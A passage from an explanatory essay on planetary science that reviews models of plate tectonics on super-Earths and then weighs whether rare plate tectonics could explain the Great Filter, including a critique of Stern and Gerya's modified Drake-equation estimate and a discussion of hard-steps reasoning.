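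The result depends on the heat supply. Valencia and colleagues also modelled a planet with a third of the heat, whose plate would be 88 kilometres thick at one Earth mass and, scaled in the same way, about 41 kilometres thick at five Earth masses. The 41-kilometre plate would be nearly as thick as Earth's, with about twice the friction at its base. The driving stress in these low-heat cases was only 1 to 6 megapascals, and the team thought subduction would be difficult.

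O'Neill and Lenardic (2007), in *Geological consequences of super-sized Earths*, reached the opposite conclusion and expected large planets to have stagnant or episodic lids. In their simulations, increasing a planet's radius lowered the ratio of driving to resisting stress. Higher gravity strengthened the faults more than it increased the buoyancy forces.

The disagreement is partly about how to scale up a model of Earth. Tackley, Ammann and colleagues (2012), in *Mantle Dynamics in Super-Earths*, relay a suggestion that O'Neill and Lenardic may not have adjusted all their quantities consistently for planet size. Their simulations also made viscosity too insensitive to temperature, letting it vary by a factor of about a thousand across the shell, when in real silicate rock it can vary by a factor of more than ten billion.

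Where a planet's heat comes from also matters. In *Plate tectonics on super-Earths*, van Heck and Tackley (2011) found that size made no difference to the likelihood of plates when radioactive heat warmed the mantle from within, but larger planets were more likely to have them when the heat came from the core. Once they allowed for the greater density of larger planets, size increased the likelihood in both cases. But a hotter interior can also make plates less likely. Lourenço and colleagues point out that it makes the mantle runnier, which can weaken the mantle's grip on the stiff shell above.

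The effect of pressure on viscosity is less certain. The pressure at the base of the mantle in a planet of ten Earth masses is about ten times that in Earth, and Tackley and colleagues calculated that rock there could be too stiff to flow. In their simulations, trapped heat then built up until the rock softened enough to convect. Plates remained likely on planets with Earth-like surface temperatures and water. The smallest planet needed half the yield stress of the others to avoid a stagnant lid, which suggests that size helps. But Takehiro Miyagoshi's team also simulated the extreme pressures and found sluggish mantles under thick, stagnant shells, as described in Science News Explores' *Super-earths not a place for plate tectonics*. Preliminary models from 2011 found that the most favourable mass for plate tectonics was just over Earth's.

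Most of these results count against the idea that large planets cannot have plates, but they don't make plates inevitable.

### How much water matters

Valencia and colleagues expected even dry super-Earths to have plates. They estimated that adding water to a planet of Earth's mass would roughly halve the yield strength of its shell, promoting plate tectonics about as much as doubling its mass would.

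Water may have a much larger effect than that. Dry rock has a friction coefficient of 0.6 to 0.8. Water at high pressure in cracks pushes back against the weight of the rock above, which could reduce the effective coefficient to about 0.03. Scaling laws based on more than 300 convection simulations suggest that even a planet of ten Earth masses needs a coefficient below about 0.1 for plate tectonics. If so, a dry super-Earth would usually keep a stagnant lid, and the number of planets with plates would depend mainly on how many have surface water. Van Heck and Tackley also thought that water probably mattered more than size.

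These estimates treat the shell as brittle rock that slides along faults. In *The conditions for plate tectonics on super-Earths*, Foley, Bercovici and Landuyt (2012) instead proposed that plates form when damage, which builds up as rock deforms, makes narrow zones in the shell as easy to deform as the mantle below. In their model, larger and cooler planets are more likely to have plates, but Lourenço and colleagues expect a very cold surface to thicken and strengthen the shell. The effect of surface temperature therefore depends on how the rock weakens.

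### Composition and history

A planet forms from the same cloud of gas and dust as its star, so the star's composition roughly indicates the composition of the planet's rock. How that rock melts depends on its composition, and the resulting crust may be too thick or too light to sink. In *Stellar Chemical Clues As To The Rarity of Exoplanetary Tectonics*, Unterborn and colleagues (2017) estimated that about a third of stellar compositions would allow plates to sink.

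If that is right, composition alone makes plate tectonics less common but not extremely rare. The estimate covers only sinking, so some planets that pass this test would still have shells too strong to break. It is also tentative because, according to Lourenço and colleagues, researchers have only begun to explore what crusts form on planets unlike Earth, and it is not yet clear when a thick, light crust prevents subduction.

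Two planets with the same size, heat and composition could have different tectonic regimes. In some simulations, otherwise identical planets keep whichever regime they start with, moving plates or a stagnant lid. A giant impact, an early burst of melting or the loss of an ocean could decide which regime a planet gets. Astronomers could then know a planet's present properties perfectly and still be unable to tell whether it has plates. A planet can also change regime as it cools, so the share of planets with plates today may differ from the share that ever had them.

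### Simulations of a known planet

Meier and colleagues modelled the super-Earth GJ 486b, which has about 2.8 times Earth's mass and orbits a small red star every 1.5 days. The planet probably keeps the same side facing the star, and its average temperature is about 700 K (430 °C).

They varied the shell's yield stress from 10 to 300 megapascals and tried different temperatures for the day and night sides. With a weak shell, cold rock sank and hot rock rose all around the planet. At 300 megapascals, cold rock sank on one side and hot rock rose on the other. This happened even when the surface temperature was uniform, so the strength of the shell caused the pattern. A hot day side and a strong temperature contrast between day and night could hold the sinking rock in place, usually on the day side.

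The shell moved in every simulation because Meier and colleagues left out yield stresses high enough to produce a stagnant lid, so the study cannot show whether GJ 486b has moving plates. It suggests that a moving surface could look very different from Earth's, with much of the sinking on one side of the planet. Most known super-Earths also orbit close to their stars, so the planets astronomers can study most easily do not represent temperate ones with oceans well.

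### The 2026 verdict

In their August 2026 review, Lourenço and colleagues conclude that plate tectonics probably occurs only in a relatively narrow range of conditions. The planet's outer shell has to be weak enough to break, which usually requires water and a moderate surface temperature. Plates have to become dense enough to sink despite their light crust. The mantle has to be cool enough to pass stress on to the shell, and the planet's heat must not push it into another tectonic regime. Because the outcome also depends heavily on the planet's history, they write that plate tectonics "may be rare and not universal".

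The review's conclusion carries some weight because its authors include Stern, Gerya and Foley, who disagree about whether complex life needs plates. But the conclusion is based on theory, and the review gives no estimate of how many planets have plates. A narrow range of conditions could still include many planets if rocky planets tend to fall within it. Nobody yet knows how much water a typical temperate rocky planet has, or how strong its shell is.

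### What observations could show

Venus is the nearest place to test these ideas. Better measurements of its crust would show whether it is too light to sink, as Chen and colleagues propose. Some researchers think Venus's highlands are its equivalent of continents. If the highlands turned out to be granite-like, that would suggest Venus once had water and perhaps plates. New spacecraft could also check whether the surface is still moving and whether the lowlands fit the squishy-lid pattern. These findings would help modellers work out which obstacle matters most, though they would not show how common plates are.

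Astronomers can map heat on planets around other stars by tracking how a planet's glow changes along its orbit. Volcanoes concentrated on one side might leave a trace in the heat or gases there. But Meier and colleagues estimate that heat from the interior would change night-side temperatures on the planet LHS 3844b by only 15 to 30 K, far too little for current telescopes to detect, and they reach the same conclusion for GJ 486b.

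Plate tectonics may be easier to detect in debris from destroyed planets. White dwarfs, the remains of stars like the Sun, have such strong gravity that heavy elements soon sink out of sight. *Water On -and In- Terrestrial Planets* (2015) explains that many white dwarfs nevertheless show traces of these elements, which suggests that rock is still falling onto them. Any of that rock with the composition of continental crust could be evidence of plate tectonics.

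*A Pilot Search for Evidence of Extrasolar Earth-analog Plate Tectonics* (Jura et al., 2014) looked for signs of plate tectonics in the planetary debris on two white dwarfs. It found none, because both stars had much less strontium and barium relative to calcium than Earth's continents do. Two stars are a tiny sample, however, and continental crust makes up less than 1 per cent of Earth's mass. Debris from a planet like Earth would therefore be mostly mantle and core, unless the white dwarf happened to be accreting a piece of the crust.

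## Whether rare plate tectonics could be the Great Filter

If complex life needs plate tectonics and few planets have it, most planets with life never get beyond microbes. But there are so many stars that plate tectonics would have to be very rare to explain why nobody has seen another civilisation.

### The size of the filter and its place

In *The Great Filter*, Hanson (1998) argued that a civilisation able to reach other stars would probably settle them. Life on Earth has spread into every habitat it could, and a few willing settlers could start the process, however many others stayed at home. In time settlers would visibly change the places they reached, for example by surrounding stars with solar collectors. Astronomers see no sign of this among the billion trillion (10²¹) stars in Hanson's count. The chance that a given star produces such a civilisation must therefore be about 1 in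 10²¹ or less.

Hanson listed nine steps from dead matter to a civilization expanding through space: a suitable star system, molecules that copy themselves, simple cells, complex cells, sex, multicellular life, tool-using animals with big brains, humanity's present stage, and the expansion itself. At least one must be much harder than it looks. If a planet either develops plate tectonics early or never does, plate tectonics belongs in the first step. Hanson calls this kind of step discrete because a planet that fails it cannot try again. If plate tectonics started as late as Stern and Gerya propose, it would belong closer to the step for multicellular life.

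Humanity has already passed most of these steps. The more improbable they were, the less of the filter has to lie ahead of us, so rare plate tectonics would be reassuring. If the steps were all easy, something must stop nearly every civilisation after it reaches our stage, and Hanson named nuclear war and ecological collapse as candidates. Finding animals on many planets would therefore be bad news. Finding microbes would not count against plate tectonics as the filter, since Ward and Brownlee expected microbes to be widespread.

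Hanson also warned that an improbable step may not be improbable enough to account for the whole filter. The galaxy has about 10¹¹ stars, so a condition that allowed one civilisation per galaxy would account for only 11 of the 21 powers of ten. Something else would have to explain why nobody has arrived from another galaxy.

### Stern and Gerya's calculation

Stern and Gerya set themselves a smaller task, which was to estimate how many civilisations in our own galaxy are sending out radio signals at any one time. They started from the Drake equation, which the astronomer Frank Drake proposed in 1961:

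N = R × fp × ne × fl × fi × fc × L

| Factor | Meaning | Low value | High value |
|---|---|---|---|
| R | Stars formed in the galaxy each year | 1 | 1 |
| fp | Share of stars with planets | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| ne | Habitable planets in each such system | 1 | 5 |
| fl | Share of habitable planets where life begins | 1 | 1 |
| fi | Share of those where intelligence and civilisation develop | 1 | 1 |
| fc | Share of civilisations that broadcast | 0.1 | 0.2 |
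| L | Years for which they broadcast | 1,000 | 100,000,000 |

Drake and his colleagues made these guesses in 1961, and the high values multiply to 50 million civilisations. Stern and Gerya replaced fi, which Drake had set at 1, with the product of two smaller fractions. The first, foc, is the share of habitable planets that have both oceans and continents. The second, fpt, is the share of those planets where plates have moved for at least 500 million years.

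To estimate foc, they asked how much surface water a planet can have. Earth's oceans make up 0.0224 per cent of its mass. With less than about 0.3 of that water, Earth's mid-ocean ridges would no longer be mostly under water, and new crust would not absorb the water that helps it subduct. With more than about 1.2 times as much water as now, Earth would have too little dry land. The acceptable range for an Earth-size planet is therefore 0.007 to 0.027 per cent of its mass. The range is 0.04 percentage points wide for a Mars-size planet and 0.009 for the largest super-Earth they considered.

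They then compared these windows with how much water planets might have. Water-rich bodies from the outer part of a planetary system could deliver water equal to up to 3.8 per cent of a planet's mass, and icy worlds such as Europa and Callisto may be up to 55 per cent water. Dividing the widest window by the smaller range gives 0.04/3.8, or about 0.01, which is the upper limit of foc. Dividing the narrowest window by the larger range gives the lower limit, 0.009/55, or about 0.0002.

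For fpt, they started with the estimate that a third of stellar compositions would let plates sink. They halved this to 0.17 because about half of all rocky planets may be small ones like Mars, whose mantles probably convect too weakly for lasting plate tectonics. They expect the true share to be lower, since super-Earths may also lack plate tectonics and steady subduction needs a mantle within a limited range of temperatures, but they could not quantify either effect.

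The product of the two shares is less than 0.00003 at the low end and less than 0.002 at the high end. This lowers the number of civilisations to less than 0.006 or less than 100,000, respectively. A number below one means that the galaxy would usually contain no broadcasting civilisation.

### Where the reduction comes from

In this calculation, a share of 0.17 for plate tectonics reduces the number of civilisations about sixfold, while the water requirement reduces it by a factor of 100 to 5,000. In the optimistic case of 50 million civilisations, plate tectonics alone could bring the number below one only if fewer than 1 in 50 million otherwise suitable planets had it, and the composition estimate behind the 0.17 is far higher than that.

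Almost all the planets that fail the water test are too wet, so the calculation is mainly about drowned continents. It excludes these planets because Stern and Gerya think technology needs dry land, but many of them could have plate tectonics.

The figure for foc also depends on the questionable assumption that every amount of water is equally likely. Dividing one range by another makes a planet as likely to be between 2 and 3 per cent water as between 0 and 1 per cent. If planets were instead spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, with as many between 0.01 and 0.1 per cent as between 0.1 and 1, about a fifth of Earth-size planets would fall in the window, using Stern and Gerya's range of 0.008 to 3.8 per cent for delivered water. Stern and Gerya do have some independent support for a low figure. In published simulations of planets forming around small red stars, between 0.06 and 0.22 per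 cent of the planets had the right amount of water, though planets around stars like the Sun may differ.

The upper edge of the window is uncertain too. Stern and Gerya cite a model in which some land survives until Earth has two to three oceans of water, but they chose the stricter limit to ensure substantial land. A limit of three oceans would triple the window's width.

A planet can also store water in its mantle. Guimond, Spohn and colleagues (2026), in *Water Versus Land on Temperate Rocky Planets*, estimate that mantle minerals can hold less than 0.2 per cent of the planet's mass in water, or about nine Earth oceans. Stern and Gerya argue that this store does not widen the window, because the mantle fills up and then holds a stable amount. But *Exo-Geoscience Perspectives Beyond Habitability* (Spohn, Roberge and colleagues, 2026) reports that Earth's mantle is far from full. A planet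 that received too much water might therefore bury some of the excess.

Even the right amount of water does not guarantee a mixture of land and sea. Höning and Spohn (2022), in *Land Fraction Diversity on Earth-like Planets and Implications for their Habitability*, modelled Earth-size planets that all had plates. Rivers wash sediment off the continents, and subducting plates carry the wet sediment down to where new continental rock forms. More land can therefore lead to still more land, while erosion limits this growth. If the feedback is strong, small early differences push a planet towards being nearly all land or nearly all ocean, and a balance like Earth's is hard to keep. In an earlier model, *Bifurcation in the growth of continental crust* (2019), planets of the same age, size and total water could end up at either extreme.

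Spohn and colleagues attribute to Höning and Spohn an estimate that a few per cent of planets have a favourable split between land and water, several times Stern and Gerya's highest value. The land and ocean planets in the 2022 model differed by only about 5 K in average temperature, but both were less fertile than Earth. Höning and Spohn estimated that their biological productivity would be a third to a half lower than Earth's, whereas the 2026 review puts it at only about 1 per cent of Earth's. Both papers suggest that such planets might not produce enough oxygen for complex life. If so, the balance of land and water matters for the evolution of animals as well as for technology.

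### Whether the totals explain the silence

Stern and Gerya made an arithmetic error at the low end of their result. They give 200 as Drake's minimum number of civilisations, but the low values they list multiply to 20. Correcting this lowers their smallest result from 0.006 to 0.0006. They also tried shorter broadcasting times, from 400 years to 7.8 million years, and reported less than 0.0004 to less than 20,000 civilisations, but their listed inputs give about 0.0002 and 8,000. The range is so wide that these corrections don't change the overall conclusion.

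The top of the range does not explain the silence, because a galaxy with 100,000 broadcasting civilisations would be as crowded as the one described by many of the older estimates that Stern and Gerya set out to correct.

The bottom of the range looks more promising, but much of the reduction there comes from L. With the low values in the table and a combined share of 0.00003, a new broadcasting civilisation appears about every 1.7 million years, but the galaxy seldom contains one because each lasts only 1,000 years. Over the galaxy's roughly 10 billion years, about 6,000 would have appeared, or some 3,000 if each took as long to develop as humanity did. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, note that even slow ships could cross the galaxy in about 100 million years, so one lasting civilisation among those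 thousands could have settled it long ago. To prevent that, something would have to stop nearly all of them after they learned to broadcast, and humanity would still have that filter ahead of it.

Stern and Gerya can reply that their figures are only upper limits. They assume that every planet that passes both tests produces intelligence, and they don't separately reduce fpt for the requirement that plate tectonics last 500 million years. The true number of civilisations could therefore be much smaller. But an upper limit doesn't establish that the number is small enough for a Great Filter, and the factors they left out might have little to do with plate tectonics.

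In 2024 Stern told the science magazine Eos that the combined share was "very hard to pin down". Michael Wong, a planetary scientist not involved in the work, thought it sensible to add geology to the Drake equation, but he considered the two shares highly uncertain and said he did not know how to even try to estimate them.

Spohn and colleagues start from estimates by Scherf and colleagues that 0.5 to 2 per cent of the galaxy's stars could host a planet with air like Earth's, and that about 1 in 10,000 of those planets has such air. That leaves about 100,000 planets. Requiring a favourable split between land and water reduces the number to a few thousand, and they put the chance of an Earth-like biosphere at 1 in 10⁸. They do not estimate the likelihood of plate tectonics because it is difficult to state. In their calculation, Earth-like worlds are rare mostly because few planets have the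 right air, and a few thousand such worlds would still be too many to explain an empty galaxy unless further steps were improbable.

### What Earth's own plates can tell us

Earth is the only planet known to have complex life, and it also has plate tectonics. But it is not a random sample of planets, because we could only have found ourselves on a planet where observers can evolve. If observers need plate tectonics, all of them will find it on their own planet, however rare it is elsewhere.

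An invented example shows how this selection effect works. Suppose that plate tectonics is either necessary for observers or irrelevant to them, and that either 1 per cent or 50 per cent of suitable planets have it. The four combinations start out equally probable, and we then take into account that Earth has plate tectonics.

| Invented case | Starting probability | Chance that an observer's planet has plates | Revised probability |
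|---|---|---|---|
| Needed and rare | 25% | 100% | 40% |
| Needed and common | 25% | 100% | 40% |
| Not needed and rare | 25% | 1% | 0.4% |
| Not needed and common | 25% | 50% | 20% |

The probability that plates are needed rises from 50 to about 80 per cent, while the probability that they are rare falls from 50 to about 40 per cent. Earth's plates are therefore some evidence for Ward and Brownlee's claim that plates are needed and slight evidence against their claim that plates are rare. The probability that plates are both needed and rare, as a filter requires, rises from 25 to 40 per cent. But if plates are needed, observing them on Earth is no evidence of how rare they are.

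The result also depends on a disputed rule of reasoning. The essay *SIA doomsday the filter is ahead* uses the self-indication assumption, which gives more weight to possible worlds that contain more observers. In the invented example, a world where plates are common has 50 times as many observers on planets with plates as a world where they are rare. The rule therefore leaves the probability that plates are needed at 50 per cent but lowers the probability that they are rare to about 2 per cent. The essay applies the same reasoning to the Great Filter and concludes that it is more likely to lie ahead of us. Anyone who accepts the rule needs much stronger geological evidence before believing that plates are rare.

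### Whether intelligence needed improbable steps

If plates are too common to be the whole filter, the rest might lie in biology. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter argued that intelligence usually takes far longer to evolve than a planet has, so the few planets where it appears at all tend to produce it late. Humans appeared when Earth was about 4.6 billion years old, and Earth may stay habitable for only about another billion years. If intelligence usually evolved quickly, we would expect to find ourselves on a younger planet.

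Hanson illustrated the reasoning with five locks that someone must pick by trial and error within an hour. The locks would take an average of 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours to pick. In the rare runs where all five open in time, the three hardest take about 0.20, 0.24 and 0.24 hours. Hard steps therefore look evenly spaced to anyone who has passed them, however hard they were. The usual candidates for hard steps are the origin of life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, complex cells, animals and humans. These are on average 0.84 billion years apart. Mills and colleagues accept that this spacing is consistent with Carter's model.

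Mills and colleagues nevertheless doubt that any of these steps was improbable. Biologists often call a step improbable because it seems to have happened only once, but the first lineage to succeed may have taken the food and space that later ones needed. Other lineages may have succeeded and then died out without leaving recognisable fossils. The light-harvesting organelles of plants and algae, for example, descend from a bacterium that an ancestor absorbed more than a billion years ago. Biologists long thought this had happened only once, until they found an amoeba, *Paulinella chromatophora*, whose ancestors had done much the same with a different bacterium about 100 million years ago. Only three such species are known, and if they had lived and died out in the distant past, nobody would know about them.

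They attribute humanity's late arrival to the state of the planet. Judging by the highest settlements, people need at least 53 to 59 per cent of today's oxygen level to live somewhere permanently. Oxygen has stayed above that range for only about the past 400 million years, or about 9 per cent of Earth's history. Open fires need about 88 per cent of today's level. Intelligence may have appeared soon after Earth became fit for it, in which case its late arrival would not show that it was unlikely.

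This argument weakens the case for a biological filter but does not rule out a geological one. Mills and colleagues include modern-style plate tectonics among the changes that may have made later forms of life possible. They also accept that a planet's starting mass or composition could be a "try-once" condition, like Hanson's discrete steps, and that a change such as the rise of oxygen might itself be improbable. They do not know how typical Earth is in these respects.

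Their proposal is testable. If neither biology nor geology requires an improbable step, oxygen-rich air and signs of technology should be common on Earth-like planets that are old enough. If astronomers instead find many planets with life but hardly any with oxygen, the obstacle could be the evolution of photosynthesis or the geology that lets oxygen build up.
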